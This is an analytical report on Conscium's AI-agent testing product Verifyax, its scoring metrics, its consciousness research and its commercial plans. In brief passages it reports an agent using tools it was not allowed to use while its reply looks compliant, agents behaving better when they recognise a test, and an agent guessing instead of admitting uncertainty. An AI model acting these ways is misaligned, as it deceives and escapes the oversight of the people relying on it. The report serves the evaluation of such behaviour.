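Suppose the travel agent answers questions from a company's expenses guide. (The numbers that follow are also invented.) The game maker splits the guide into short passages, writes some questions, and links each question to every passage that a good answer should include. These links form a bipartite graph, meaning that each link joins members of two separate groups, here a question and a passage. The game maker then gives the questions, without the answers, to an interrogator character, which puts them to the agent.

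One question is how to claim for a hotel in Paris. The relevant passages cover the price limit, the need for a manager's approval, the deadline and the rule on breakfast. The agent explains the first three but omits the fourth, so its coverage is 75%. It also states that the limit doubles in December, which nothing in the guide supports, so the evaluator flags this as a hallucination, meaning something an AI system has made up. If the agent had added the mileage rate for cars, which is in the guide but irrelevant, it would have lost marks on a separate measure for extra information.

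The full results might look like this:

| Question | Linked passages | Passages covered | Coverage | Unsupported claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| How do I claim for a hotel in Paris? | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1 |
| When can I travel first class? | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| What if I lose a receipt? | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 |
| Can I bring my dog? | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The agent covered 6 of the 10 linked passages, or 60%. But the average of its three coverage scores is 67%, because averaging gives the short question about first-class travel as much weight as the longer ones. The slides do not specify which method Conscium uses, and a customer comparing two agents would need to know.

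The guide has nothing about pets, so coverage cannot be used to score the question about the dog. Conscium has a separate measure for unanswerable questions. A good agent would admit that the guide does not help. The evaluator also checks whether the agent gives the same answer when a character repeats or rewords a question, whether it cites the right passages, and whether it keeps private information private. The evaluator can compare the agent's results with those of general models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

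### What a good score establishes

A good score at level 1 would show that the agent answered these questions fully and invented little. The test is especially useful when a customer repeats it. Computing & Business gives the example of an agent that used to admit uncertainty but starts to guess after an update to its underlying model. Running the same questions before and after the update could catch the change.

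The score depends on the quality of the documents and the marking. If the guide gives last year's hotel limit, an agent that repeats it gets full marks. If the game maker fails to link a relevant passage to a question, an agent that correctly mentions the passage loses marks. The evaluator is also an AI model and can misjudge an answer.

An agent can pass a test perfectly and still make mistakes in use. An agent that makes something up in 3% of its answers has about a 5% chance of answering 100 randomly chosen questions without doing so (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If staff asked it 10,000 questions a month, about 300 of its answers would contain made-up information. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test.

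A good answer also doesn't prove that the agent behaved well while producing it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes an agent that receives a request outside its job and politely explains that it can only help with the weather. The reply looks perfect, but the agent has already used tools it was not supposed to use. Red Hat's testing method gives an agent a trust score of zero for a single violation of this kind. Conscium's level 1 report relies on the conversation and an optional interview, so it could miss the problem. A tester would look for it at level 2, which covers tools.

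### Morality and consciousness

The method depends on having a correct answer to compare with the agent's behaviour, and such answers are harder to write at the higher levels. Several plans might be equally good at level 3, and people disagree about what is right at level 4. For example, one of the bias tests in Conscium's slides checks whether an agent favours equity (giving people what they need) over equality (giving everyone the same). Many people would dispute that equity is always better, so an agent could fail the test for holding a respectable moral view.

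Conscium has tried to collect a wider range of opinions through its app Moral Me, which gathers moral dilemmas from the public to help train agents on human values, according to Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing. Digiday also mentions games in which a player has to cooperate, share and make sacrifices to survive. These games could show whether an agent cooperates, but they would reveal less about its "internal states", since a selfish agent would also cooperate if that were the way to win.

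Level 5 has no accepted test. In *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, Bayne (2026) raised the possibility that our understanding of consciousness is fundamentally wrong. Conversation is an especially poor guide, because chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. AI Magazine cited a 2024 study in which 67% of participants attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. Hulme disagreed with them but thought their assumption was reasonable, given how well such systems act as if they were conscious.

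Hulme told the magazine that Conscium plans to check agents for consciousness as they become more intelligent, so that people would notice if they had built a machine that suffers. But the research that Conscium funds at Solms's laboratory suggests that even a very simple agent might feel something if it has needs of its own. If so, intelligence may be the wrong guide to when checks are needed, and Conscium should be concerned about some simple agents before highly intelligent ones.

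### From platform to product

Startups Magazine reported the launch of the testing platform and called agent verification Conscium's "first commercial offering". Organisations would send in their agents, and Conscium would certify those that were fit for their jobs. The article is undated, but the launch probably came in spring 2025 or soon afterwards, because Hulme calls 2025 "the year of the AI agent" and mentions the craze for AI pictures of people as packaged Barbie dolls, which spread that April.

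Hulme's sales pitch was that companies were trusting agents with too much. He told AI Magazine in January 2026 that using them was like deploying "an army of intoxicated graduates" across an organisation. That month WPP (2026) opened Agent Hub, an internal app store for its agents, and its announcement included a picture of agents with a "Verified" badge. The badge does not show whether Conscium checked them.

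On 6 March, Exponential-e (2026), a British IT services company that had recently appointed Hulme as a strategic adviser, announced a partnership with Conscium. It planned to combine Conscium's tests with its own secure computing infrastructure and offer them to businesses and public bodies, including those in heavily regulated industries. This could help Conscium reach customers outside advertising.

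In the announcement, Charvet said that organisations "need certainty that agents will operate precisely as designed". Conscium's tests only sample an agent's behaviour, so they can make customers more confident but not certain. Exponential-e said the platform tests agents both before and during use, which would give customers a chance to spot problems that the earlier tests missed.

By October 2026 Conscium was selling the product as Verifyax. Its website had a pricing section, a free trial, a user guide, information for developers and a customer log-in page, and it also offered an "Agentic Governance Assessment". The log-in page and trial suggest that customers can run at least some tests themselves, which would let a small company serve many more customers than if its staff ran every test.

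The government-backed pilot announced in December is a more demanding use. Computing & Business gives the example of an agent that helps an intelligence analyst prepare a briefing. If the analyst asks for a detail the evidence cannot establish, the agent should point out the gap instead of filling it with something plausible. The pilot will examine whether Verifyax's assessments are useful before departments deploy an agent, and whether monitoring can detect later changes in the agent's behaviour.

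Searches up to early December 2026 found no published test results for any agent, and the only named user was WPP, which part-owns Conscium. Outsiders cannot judge Verifyax without some results, though private testing is normal because few companies want to advertise their agents' faults. It would help to know how many agents fail, since a certificate that every agent receives is worth little. It would also help to know whether agents that pass later make fewer mistakes at work.

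### Neuroax and the neuromorphic plans

Conscium planned to make neuromorphic computing its second source of profit. It would build spiking neural networks and a "Neuromorphic PaaS" (platform as a service), which customers would rent online. Neuroax, which Conscium had not released by October 2026, is presumably the result, judging by its name.

Conscium has good scientific contacts in this field. Its adviser Furber co-wrote *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*. Another adviser, Eshraghian, founded snnTorch, a software library for building spiking networks. Hulme told AI Magazine that Conscium was "already showing some improvements" in energy use and in how well its systems adapt. He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the energy savings would matter to a customer.

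Hardware could be an obstacle. Graphics processors handle spikes poorly, so a service that ran on them might lose much of the energy saving. Specialised chips would do better, but few customers own any. Conscium could buy the chips and rent out access to them, though that would require far more money than its 2024 accounts showed.

One of the neuromorphic projects is also about consciousness. Knowledge Engineering's *eXCube for Machine consciousness* describes a joint project with Conscium that uses NeuCube, a spiking network design developed by Kasabov, another of the advisers. The first phase looks for patterns in brain scans that distinguish meaningful sights and sounds from meaningless ones, and the second aims to build machines that make the same distinction. The consultancy reports that the system can detect and explain such patterns, but doesn't give its accuracy. The consultancy hopes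 the work will lead to machines with "conscious perception", but a program could learn to sort meaningful sounds from noise without consciously hearing anything. The project may still produce useful technology, and it is the clearest overlap between Conscium's research and its business plans.

### Changing descriptions

In 2024 Conscium introduced itself as an "applied AI consciousness research organisation". The 2025 slides put the commercial side first, describing Conscium as "in the business of providing safe, efficient AI" and listing consciousness research last of the three disciplines it would combine to do so. The mission Startups Magazine reported that year was to develop safe and efficient AI in line with human values, and did not mention consciousness.

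The change was uneven, because the description also varied with the audience. In January 2026 AI Magazine still called Conscium a research lab "dedicated to the understanding of conscious AI". Two months later Exponential-e, which was about to offer Conscium's tests to cautious corporate and public-sector customers, called it "a leading UK AI safety start-up". By October the slogan on Conscium's website was "Intelligent Systems, Understood", which does not mention consciousness and could describe either a testing company or a laboratory that studies minds.

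### Does the business serve the research?

On a generous reading, Conscium sells tests so that it can afford to study consciousness. The timing gives this some support. Conscium's first paper on consciousness went to a journal in September 2024, months before the company had a product to advertise. It has since paid for research at Solms's laboratory and helped to start PRISM. A company that only wanted publicity could have chosen something cheaper and less likely to worry a government department. But the owners' money must have paid for most of the early work, and Conscium has not published its revenue, so there is no evidence yet that sales have paid for any research.

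A more sceptical reading is that Conscium runs an ordinary testing business and uses consciousness to get attention. Its main product resembles others on the market. Cognigy, which makes customer-service agents, lets users test an agent against an invented character with a personality and a mission, such as a curious diner asking about exotic dishes. Parloa, which also makes such agents, runs simulated conversations hundreds or thousands of times to find faults. *Exabeam launches open-source Praxen to verify AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) describes a free tool that checks whether an agent's permissions and controls match its job. None of these products needs a theory of consciousness, and neither does Conscium's level 1 test.

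Conscium's research does help it stand out from these rivals. When Conscium launched the testing platform, Startups Magazine named four of the company's advisers, Friston, Solms, Seth and Peters, who all study the brain or mind. None is known for testing software. Conscium's registration page for the debate between Solms and Humphrey also had a link to the free trial of Verifyax at the top.

The founders' interest in consciousness is probably sincere, since they spent money on it before it could bring in customers. But the sceptical reading fits the current product better, because Verifyax could do most of its work without the research. Both sides of the company, however, put agents in simulated worlds and watch what they do. Conscium could also argue that a company has to learn to test simple skills before it can test for consciousness.

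That argument has a technical problem. Verifyax was designed to test agents as black boxes, whereas Solms and colleagues base their case for feeling on how an agent works inside. Two agents could behave identically in a simulation even if only one had the needs and uncertainty that their theory requires. To apply the theory, Conscium would have to persuade customers to let it inspect their agents' internal workings. But a company that learned its agents might be suffering could have to redesign or withdraw them, so few companies would pay to find out unless the law required it.
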